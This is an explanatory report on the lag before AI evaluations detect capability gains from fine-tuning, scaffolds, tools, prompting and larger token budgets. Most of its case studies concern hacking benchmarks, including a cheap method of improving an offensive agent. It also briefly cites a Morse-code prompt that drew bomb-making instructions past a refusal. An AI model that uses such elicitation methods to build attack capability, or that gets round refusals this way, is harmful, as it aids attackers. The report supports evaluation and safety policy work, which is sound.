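# How quickly AI evaluations detect new fine-tuning methods, scaffolds and other changes that make models more capable

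## What changes after an AI model has been tested, and what is the detection lag?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run evaluations to judge, among other things, whether a system could help someone break into computers or make a weapon. Each result describes the system as it was when tested. Afterwards, people can make the same model more capable by training it a little further, connecting it to tools or writing better instructions for it. The detection lag is the time between such a change and the first evaluation that shows its effect.

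A case from computer security shows how much the software around a model can matter. In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), researchers at Meta tested language models on hacking exercises. They generated the exercises at random, to keep models from relying on memorised answers, and averaged the scores over several attempts. Most models failed outright at the exercises on memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite parts of its own memory. Soon afterwards Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, presented Naptime, a framework meant to let a model work the way a human security researcher does. It gave the model the tools such a researcher would use, which *HonestCyberEval* (2024) lists as debuggers, code browsers and a Python interpreter. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that scores in one category of Meta's exercises then rose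 from near the bottom of the scale to the very top, and credits the design of the program around the model. The two teams tested different sets of models, so some of the rise may come from the models themselves. Still, anyone who had read only the first result would have greatly underestimated what language models could do in this field.

### What people can change

The core of a model is its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, these are numbers that set the strength of each connection between the nodes of a neural network. During pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains the model again.

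Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, selected set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. The trainer can supply worked examples for the model to imitate, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The worked examples can also come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Some researchers have successfully fine-tuned models with as few as 1,000 such examples.

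Other changes can leave the model's weights alone and alter what surrounds it. A prompt is the text given to the model, and a better prompt may produce a better answer. Tools are things the model can operate, such as a web browser or a command line. A scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, runs the tools, stores notes and determines what happens next. AutoGPT, a popular scaffold in 2023, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, put them in order, save them and carry them out. A model and its surroundings together make up a system, so GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. A scaffold doesn't have to be elaborate. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reports strong results from a simple design on another set of hacking exercises, where an earlier team had used specially built interactive tools.

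Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates advanced models. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. A user who wants more out of a model would use the same techniques. An evaluator's result therefore goes out of date whenever somebody finds a technique that the evaluator did not have.

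*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "post-training enhancements" to techniques that improve a model after its initial training, and sorted them into five classes.

| Class | What somebody does | Example | The model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Teaches the model to use something new | WebGPT: GPT-3 with a web browser, fine-tuned on demonstrations by people browsing | Usually change |
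| Prompting | Changes the text that goes in | A few solved problems placed before the new one | Stay the same |
| Scaffolding | Writes a program that structures the model's reasoning and passes information between copies of it | Voyager, a Minecraft player that saves the code it writes to a library of skills | Stay the same |
| Solution choice | Generates many answers and selects one | Majority vote, which submits the most common answer | Stay the same in a majority vote |
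| Data | Produces more or better material for fine-tuning | Minerva: a model fine-tuned on scientific papers with their mathematical notation intact | Change |

The classes overlap, and a single enhancement may take several steps. Verification, a method of solution choice, starts with a model attempting thousands of mathematical word problems. The researchers then fine-tune that model to predict which attempts were correct, producing a second model that rates answers. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 answers, and the one the second model rates highest is submitted. A later team improved the rating model by having people check every step of the reasoning in the training examples, where the first team had checked only the final answers. An evaluator still using the first version would by then have been testing with an outdated method. Davidson and colleagues express the size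 of each gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

Their survey came before developers began training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Longer reasoning fits the same definition, since it raises performance without a new round of pre-training. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and whoever runs a model can usually limit how many it uses on a task. With a higher limit, the model can break the problem into smaller steps, compare alternatives and start again after a mistake. This change requires no new invention, because a later user with more money can simply set the limit ten times higher than the evaluator did.

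According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from bigger training runs, but those since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training techniques and extra computing power at the time of use. Companies do much of this work before release, when a final evaluation can still cover it. But other people can apply many of the same techniques after the evaluators have finished.

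### How to count the lag

Any change after a model's main training that alters what the system can do is a modification. Its detection lag is the difference between two dates:

detection lag = date of the first evaluation result that shows the effect − date on which the modification became usable

The detection lag is specific to each capability. Researchers who invent a prompting method normally publish benchmark results with it, so if they tested it on arithmetic, the public lag for arithmetic is about zero. Whether the method also helps a model plan a cyberattack may stay unknown until somebody tests for that, and the lag for cyberattacks grows until then.

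The detection lag is the time it takes to notice a modification, reproduce it, test it and report the result. Noticing it can take indefinitely long, because the inventor of a method may never publish it. Davidson and colleagues list how to quickly identify new and potentially dangerous enhancements as an open policy question. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models "sometimes long after initial release". Even a trivial change can go unnoticed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release. Evaluators still needed to find that prompt, although it probably got around a refusal without adding to the model's knowledge.

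Once evaluators know of a method, they still have to make it work on the model they are testing. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. A team may have the published code for a scaffold and still see no improvement at first. It is then hard to tell whether the scaffold does not help this model or the team has not yet set it up properly. AISI asks its researchers to write up negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues do not repeat the work.

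AISI's checklist calls for a suitable baseline, which here would be the same model without the modification. Without that baseline, a high score shows that the system is capable, but not whether the modification made it so. The checklist also calls for a pilot study before the main experiment and precautions against data leakage, in which test material gets into the training data.

Reporting is the stage that outsiders can study most easily, and in academic papers it is often incomplete. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of the evaluation. Of the full-text articles on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Without the date and the settings, a reader cannot tell which modifications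 a result covers or calculate a detection lag from it.

Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best publicly available model at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5, but this figure depends heavily on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that state their date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, which is probably more reliable. Both figures measure the gap on the day of the test, before the months of writing and review. The papers are academic work in fields such as medicine, law and education, so the figures do not apply to the tests that developers and government institutes run on new models before release.

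The start of the detection lag is harder to date than its end, because different people get hold of a method at different times. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI* dates the start of the Naptime project to mid-2023 and its public announcement to 20 June 2024. Google's researchers may therefore have had a working version for up to a year before the public heard of it, though the real head start was probably shorter because the tool would have taken time to build. Suppose that a developer gets a scaffold working in March and publishes it in June, and that an institute reports its effect in September. The lag is six months for the developer's own use and three months for the public's. The longer figure matters for anything the developer does with the system internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names systems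 in internal use as a particular gap in public knowledge.

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own computers, outsiders can fine-tune the model only if the company offers that service. Once the weights are published, anybody with suitable hardware can begin fine-tuning the same day, outside any monitored environment. The date on which a privately fine-tuned version first worked may then be known to only one person. Evaluators can still say that the detection lag is no longer than the time since the weights were published, but this limit is of little use for a model that has been public for two years.

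### Effect and presence

Whether an AI system can do more than before and whether someone has altered it are separate questions. Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it to use several tools, including a translation system, yet Davidson and colleagues found no significant improvement in its translation scores. Conversely, a user who writes a better prompt or raises the token budget gets more out of a system without changing its weights.

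Finding an alteration and finding its effect also require different methods. Evaluators find an effect by running tests. An alteration can be found by comparing the model's weights with the original, which is quick but doesn't show what the altered model can do. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse the inputs and outputs of their APIs to catch risky enhancements while customers are using them. This works only where the developer runs the model. Davidson and colleagues also conclude that monitoring access to large quantities of AI chips would detect the training of a new frontier model but miss enhancements that need little computing power.

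The detection lag, as defined above, concerns a change's effect on the model's capabilities. Checking for the change itself can still shorten the lag, because a developer who sees an unfamiliar scaffold in the traffic completes the noticing stage early. The developer must still reproduce the scaffold and test it to learn how much more capable it makes the model.

### Who needs the answer

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually decide whether to release a model. The developer considers how the system could cause harm, designs stand-in tasks for those harms, and tries to get the model to do the tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or deals with the risk; otherwise, the developer takes it to be safe. That inference holds only if the evaluators brought out everything the model can do, and the paper lists leaving out available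 post-training enhancements as one cause of false negatives. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues treat any measured level of dangerous capability as a lower bound.

Government institutes evaluate models to inform ministers and officials. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. A single score is not enough for this, so AISI also uses elicitation to estimate what different kinds of attacker could get from a model, given their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. A cheap and simple new scaffold can change that estimate for the least skilled attackers without changing the best result on record.

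Regulators need to know the detection lag wherever a rule ties precautions to capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart propose that such rules should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption of adequate elicitation, and justify them to outside experts. Late detection is a bigger problem when a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall them. The decision to publish therefore has to allow for modifications that nobody has made yet. A company that runs its own model can still restrict access if an evaluation finds a new capability, even months after release.

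## How much more capable can a modification make a model?

How much a late evaluation matters depends on how much the modification it missed improves the model. The modification might add only a point or two to a score, or it might turn a system that fails at a dangerous task into one that usually succeeds. Score gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, because five percentage points may be trivial on one and a large step on another. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain to put them on one scale.

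### Compute-equivalent gain

The calculation starts with a model that took an amount of computing C to train. The researcher measures its performance, p, then adds the enhancement and measures the new performance, p*. Next comes an estimate of C′, the training compute with which a model of the same family would reach p* without the enhancement. The last step is a division:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

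A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved the score on that benchmark as much as five times more training would have.

Toolformer shows how this works in practice. It is a model with 6.7 billion weights, which its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. The original model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. With its tools, Toolformer outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had no tools, and its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Since GPT-3 still scored lower, C′ must be larger than that:

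compute-equivalent gain > (3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.7

The fine-tuning used a little under 0.1% as much compute as the original training. It ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total was about 10¹⁹ operations.

On question answering, Davidson and colleagues could show only that the gain was above 7. The figure of 20 therefore applies to Toolformer on certain benchmarks and does not measure a general increase in ability. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic, while more training usually improves it at almost everything.

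Most of the enhancements in the survey have a gain above 5, and many have a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of the methods that need no fine-tuning use much more compute for every answer.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
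| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT | About 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 times |
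| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues took their scores from the papers that introduced each method and ran no experiments themselves. Inventors tend to choose benchmarks on which their method does well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, so some of the difference between their scores may not be due to tools.

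Where no larger model was available for a direct comparison, the survey assumes that multiplying training compute by a given factor always raises the score by the same number of points. In one case, 200 times more compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and an enhancement raised it by 8. The estimated gain is therefore 200 to the power of 8/20, or about 8. The same assumption gives a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics benchmark for Minerva, the model fine-tuned on scientific papers, when it uses majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. A huge figure can mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark, so matching the enhancement through training alone would take an enormous amount of compute. The measure cannot be used for many scaffolds, because a model that cannot run code or browse the web cannot do the task at any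 size.

The survey's examples use GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models from 2023 or earlier. In 2022, step-by-step prompting improved performance as much as nine times more training would have, but Davidson and colleagues found a smaller gain when they repeated the estimate with more recent models. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes later tests that evaluators from eight countries and the European Commission ran on two unnamed models, E and F. On a set of hacking exercises, adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered Model E's success rate from 67.5% to 62.0% and Model F's from 56.5% to 55.6%.

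### What $36 adds to a hacking agent

An agent is a model with a scaffold that lets it take one action after another. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent without help from a stronger model or an expert. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a mid-sized model with published weights, and 90 exercises from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark built from a hacking competition for high-school students. It used 54 of the exercises to develop improvements and the other 36 to measure the results.

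The attacker in this experiment could change the number of attempts, the number of steps in each attempt, the prompt, the scaffold's workflow and the model's weights. It had eight hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, at a rental cost of less than $36. The unmodified agent had an average success rate of 0.58 with one attempt of up to 20 steps. Wei and colleagues achieved a relative improvement of more than 40% within the budget, which brought the rate above about 0.81. Revising the prompt after each failure worked better than simply trying again.

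Some of this gain comes from comparing several attempts with one. Whether that is fair depends on the target. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like and needs to succeed only once, but a login page that locks after a few failures doesn't allow this. An attacker with a single chance has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing, and the gains within the same budget were smaller. Still, after fine-tuning on just 33 of its own successful runs, the model did better on exercises it had not trained on.

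Wei and colleagues also list seven earlier evaluations of hacking ability, including reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Several allowed repeated attempts and two varied the number of steps, but none included revising the prompt between attempts, retraining the model on its own successes or letting the model redesign its workflow. Those evaluations therefore had a detection lag for all three methods from the start, even though the methods required no new discovery.

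The exercises were easy by professional standards, and the model dates from 2024. A stronger model that already solved nearly all of them would have had little room to improve. The result is better evidence that evaluators had left easy improvements untested than of how much those improvements would help a leading model today.

### Longer runs

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks and gave them far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. The scaffold was a simple loop called ReAct, in which a model acts, reads the result and acts again. It summarised earlier work when a run became too long for the model to read at once, and it let the model submit up to 999 answers. In some runs the model learned whether each answer was correct, and in others only that it had been received. A run counted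 as a success if any answer was correct.

The researchers compared results at the usual budget with results at a much larger one, averaged over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
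| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages cover models whose results differ widely, and the FrontierMath figure covers only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it was not. The lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users would get, since nobody tells them which answer is correct. A hacker does get this information, because they can see whether an attack worked.

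McFadyen and colleagues also used two sets of cyber tests that AISI had already run, in which models received feedback on whether they had succeeded. One consists of 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten models tested on it were still improving when they reached the limit. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack in 32 stages with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested on it were still improving at the limit. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because the task was too hard for it, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the stages.

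In this study, "still improving" means gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling, which is a low bar. But the study also found that newer models get more out of large token budgets. They solved harder exercises, and did so more reliably, so a test with a fixed, modest budget would have understated the progress from one model to the next.

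The international exercise seems to contradict this. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens changed its success rate very little on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking exercises, even though it had reached the lower limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. Seah and colleagues found diminishing returns before 1 million tokens for both models. This may be because Model E often repeated itself, restating nearly the same plan from one step to the next in 55.3% of its runs. Its average success rate on Cybench was only about 10%.

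Model E resembles Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones more than it resembles the newest models. Extra tokens help a model that can recognise a failed approach and try another, but a weaker model uses them to repeat itself. An evaluator who doubles one model's token budget and sees no change therefore learns little about whether extra tokens would help its successor.

How much a higher spending limit helps also depends on the task. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on both attack and defence. On Cybench, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per exercise increased DeepSeek V4 Flash's success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. On the defensive tasks, in which the model searched logs to investigate a recorded intrusion, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it used its tools more. Kassianik and colleagues attribute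 good defensive results to choosing searches carefully, which a larger budget does not provide.

### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are heavily engineered scaffolds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, mostly uses two simpler ones. It reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. If the commercial products made models much more capable, METR's published time horizons would be too low.

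In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. METR used bootstrapping, resampling its results many times and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about as often as expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference is not statistically significant.

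One possible explanation was that Claude Code needed more tokens than METR had allowed. Its score was still rising at the original limit of 8 million, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

METR acknowledges most of the check's limits. Its adaptations of the two products were rough, and better prompts might have stopped the agents from giving up early. It did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, although it doubted that doing so would more than double the time horizon. People normally use these products in conversation, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. Preliminary results also suggest that ReAct works better than Triframe for Opus 4.5 and worse for GPT-5, which would mean that METR compared each product with the stronger of its two scaffolds for that model.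 This makes it harder for the products to outperform METR's scaffolds, but it is the right comparison for judging whether METR's time horizons are too low.

### How much capability is still unused?

Some researchers think that current models can do much more than anyone has got them to do. They point out that people kept finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release, and that developers put far more work into building the next model than into studying the last one. Someone may build a better scaffold in the next three years even if nobody can name one today. Others think that developers' training now provides most of the improvement that clever scaffolds used to add. Developers reward models during training for using tools, checking their work and recovering from mistakes, which models once needed scaffolds to do.

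Changing a model's scaffold can change its score substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher in its developer's scaffold than in SWE-agent, a public one. On the HAL leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Different teams built these scaffolds with different budgets, so it is unclear from these figures which part of a scaffold made the difference.

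*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents, gives the best sign that the effect of scaffolds is shrinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench, depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Higher scores leave less room for differences, but that does not explain all of the narrowing, because moving from the worst scaffold to the best removed about 30% of the older model's failures and only about 16% of the newer models'. However, the second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models.

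The most careful experiment on this question concerns machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds and trains a model to solve a given problem. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) added the usual parts of a scaffold one at a time while holding the model, hardware and time fixed. By far the largest gain came from letting the model work directly with files and run its own code, instead of only writing a program for the scaffold to run. After that, adding elaborate search methods or teams of agents brought no statistically significant improvement. A single agent won medals in 55.7% of the competitions, against 33.3% for three agents that could send one another messages. The single agent also matched or beat four published scaffolds with every leading model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of those scaffolds scored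 slightly higher, but within the margin of error.

Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that, in strong models, training now does what the scaffold used to do. Their result also fits the Naptime case, where the decisive change was giving the model a researcher's basic tools. And it helps reconcile the HAL figures with METR's. A badly suited scaffold can still halve a strong model's score, but replacing a simple scaffold that works with an elaborate one adds little. For coding, then, an evaluator with a sound basic scaffold probably gets close to the performance others can achieve, while one with a poor scaffold may fall far short without knowing it.

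Another recent test suggests that the choice of scaffold now affects the cost of coding work more than its success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models with published weights in three scaffolds each, on 642 software tasks. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7% and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. The scaffold mattered more for one model, Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so the choice could halve the cost.

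Results outside coding are less settled. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where they carry out tasks on websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577. The paper also found that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks a model solves without changing its overall score. This is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because one newly solved task may matter more than the average.

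Small tests can exaggerate the effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 customer-service tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another. But repeating an identical run could change the result by 2 tasks, so chance may explain much of the gap. ReAct, a scaffold that had matched Claude Code in METR's coding tests, did worst here for all three models tested.

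Weaker models can probably gain the most from modifications. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, which then did much better on 3,900 questions about what other people believe. But the best of these scaffolds exploited regular patterns in the benchmark, and that part of the gain would not carry over to real conversations.

The evidence from software and machine-learning engineering favours the view that training has captured most of the available capability. Companies train heavily for coding because it earns them money, and program tests give them a clear training signal. The evidence from hacking exercises and difficult mathematics favours the opposite view, mainly because models still do better with longer runs and repeated attempts. Website tasks may belong in this second group, since the choice of scaffold still seems to matter a good deal.

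Capability gains are hardest to judge on tasks whose results nobody can check quickly, such as planning a long laboratory project. Developers have less to train on for these tasks, so models may have more unused capability, and evaluators can't quickly measure it. Evaluators could make a cautious estimate by assuming that better elicitation would make a model as good at these tasks as it already is at coding. That estimate would still miss specialised abilities that have no counterpart in coding.

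## How long have evaluations taken to catch up?

An evaluator who uses a poor scaffold or too few tokens reports a score that is too low, and readers rely on it until somebody tests again. In the cases with usable dates, that delay ranged from zero to more than a year. No systematic dataset of these delays appears to exist, so the table is a small, hand-picked sample. Several start dates are uncertain, so some delays are given only as minimums or maximums.

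| Modification and test | Usable from | Result showing the effect | Lag | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naptime's tools and repeated attempts, on Meta's memory exercises (GPT-4 Turbo) | Some time between mid-2023 and June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | At most about a year | Buffer overflow: 0.05 to 1.00. Advanced memory corruption: 0.16 to 0.76, or 0.12 to 0.55 on corrected exercises |
| ReAct, extra tools and repeated attempts, on InterCode-CTF (GPT-4o) | August 2024 for this version of the model | 3 December 2024 | About 4 months for this model, about 16 since the method and the benchmark both existed | 50% to 92% |
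| Reasoning training, on InterCode-CTF (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024 | 3 December 2024 | About 12 weeks | 57%, against 47% for GPT-4 and 30% for GPT-4o |
| Claude Code, on software tasks (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 14 March 2025 at the latest | April 2025 | At least 18 days | No major improvement |
| Codex, on software tasks (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | November 2025 for this model | November 2025 | About zero | Time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, under 1 hour in Codex |
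| Claude Code, on software tasks (Claude Opus 4.5) | 19 December 2025 at the latest | February 2026 | At least 6 weeks | No significant difference |
| Ten times more tokens, on FrontierMath (six models) | May 2025 for the oldest model | March 2026 at the earliest | At least 9 months for the oldest model | Average gain of 11.7 points |

### Meta's memory exercises

*CyberSecEval 2*, which Meta's researchers published on 18 April 2024, tested models on memory errors by giving them the source code of a small program and asking for an input that would break it. Glazunov and Brand thought this set-up unrealistically difficult. The model had to reply with only the input, in a fixed format, so it could not reason in writing first, and it could not run the program to see what happened. The top average scores were 0.05 on buffer overflows, in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory, and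 0.24 on a more varied set called advanced memory corruption. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence.

Nine weeks later, on 20 June, Glazunov and Brand published scores of 1.00 and 0.76. With Naptime's tools, a model could take up to 16 steps and start afresh up to 20 times, and an automatic check picked out any success.

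The Naptime researchers also ran Meta's original prompt, which helps separate the effect of the tools from that of extra attempts. On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with Meta's prompt and one attempt, and 0.20 with 20 attempts. In Naptime it scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model use tools and work in steps.

The rise from 0.24 to 0.76 overstates Naptime's effect. GPT-4 Turbo, which scored the 0.76, had scored only 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must belong to another model. Glazunov and Brand had also changed the test. They added AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes a program crash reliably when it misuses memory, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt to 0.32. They then removed an unintended and much easier solution that they had found in some exercises. After that, GPT-4 Turbo scored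 0.32 with Meta's prompt and 0.55 with Naptime, with 20 attempts in both cases. With the same model, exercises and number of attempts, the gain was therefore 0.23, compared with 0.52 in the headline figures.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives Meta's original results as success rates of 5% and 24%. The buffer-overflow figure is actually an average score, because a model got half a point for overwriting memory with the wrong value. Every success that Glazunov and Brand got from Meta's prompt on these exercises earned only half a point, so they expected the score to level off at about 0.50 with more attempts.

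Naptime's first results also understated what Gemini 1.5 Flash could do. The model scored only 0.26 on buffer overflows with 20 attempts, but its score rose to 0.72 when Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Work on Naptime had begun before Meta's exercises existed, so the nine weeks between the two publications don't measure the detection lag. Evidence from real software took longer to appear. In June, Glazunov and Brand wrote that these tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the team's daily work. Willison (2024) noted on his blog that by 1 November Naptime's successor had found a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite, early enough for it to be fixed before release. The successor used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Glazunov and Brand had already tested in June.

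### InterCode-CTF

The full InterCode-CTF benchmark has 100 high-school-level exercises in which the player looks for a hidden piece of text called a flag. *InterCode* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, warned that people and AI agents can rarely solve such a challenge in a single attempt. Yet the standard scaffold stopped after ten actions, and GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 exercises. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 out of 81, and by September a team with specially built interactive tools had reached 72 out of 100.

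On 3 December 2024, Palisade Research published *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, which reported a score of 95%. The researchers had started by reading the logs of failed runs. Agents often found the flag but had no turns left to submit it. They also called programs that weren't installed, and the scaffold cut off each command's output after 500 characters. The researchers raised that limit to 3,500 characters, installed the missing programs and switched on a GPT-4o feature that keeps replies in a fixed format.

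They then tried several ways of organising the agent's work. ReAct with GPT-4o solved 83% of the exercises in ten turns. The agent solved 95% (81 of 85) when it had up to 30 turns, five attempts and a plan written by the early reasoning model o1-preview. A more elaborate method, which explored several possible actions at once and kept the most promising, did no better.

Petrov and Volkov describe this work as five weeks of elicitation that raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 92%. They use 92% because that version of the agent used only GPT-4o, without plans from o1-preview. But the 40% was GPT-4's score, not GPT-4o's. The Palisade researchers had also dropped 15 exercises, most of which needed internet resources that were unavailable. On the remaining 85, GPT-4o in the old scaffold solved 30% with one attempt and 50% with ten. The fairest comparison is therefore between 50% and 92%, though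 the agent that scored 92% had only five attempts per exercise.

In the old scaffold, GPT-4o also did worse than the older GPT-4. It solved 26 exercises with one attempt and 43 with ten, while GPT-4 solved 40 and 53. An evaluator who had replaced the model but kept the scaffold would have reported a decline in hacking ability, even though GPT-4o could solve nearly all the exercises in a better scaffold.

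Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. The researchers noticed agents submitting flags that belonged to other exercises, so they told an agent to submit flags without doing the work. It got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns and were probably easy, but the test was inconclusive. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because GPT-4o had the same training data when it scored 50%. However, the better scaffold gave it more turns in which to recall an answer.

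Once Palisade decided to do the work, it took five weeks. The ReAct paper was public by March 2023 and the benchmark by August 2023, so anyone could have combined them at any point in the roughly 16 months before December 2024. The version of GPT-4o that Palisade used dates from August 2024, so the lag for that model was about four months.

### Reasoning models and coding products

The same paper gives a date for the arrival of reasoning models. The 12 September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-preview solved 49 of the 85 exercises using the old scaffold and one attempt at each. Palisade's researchers had given the other models ten attempts, but doing the same with o1-preview would have cost too much, so this first result was probably an underestimate too.

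Evaluators also had to build scaffolds that suited such models. METR originally developed the Triframe scaffold for o1-preview, but does not say when. There can thus be one delay before anyone tests a new type of model and another before anyone tests it in a suitable scaffold.

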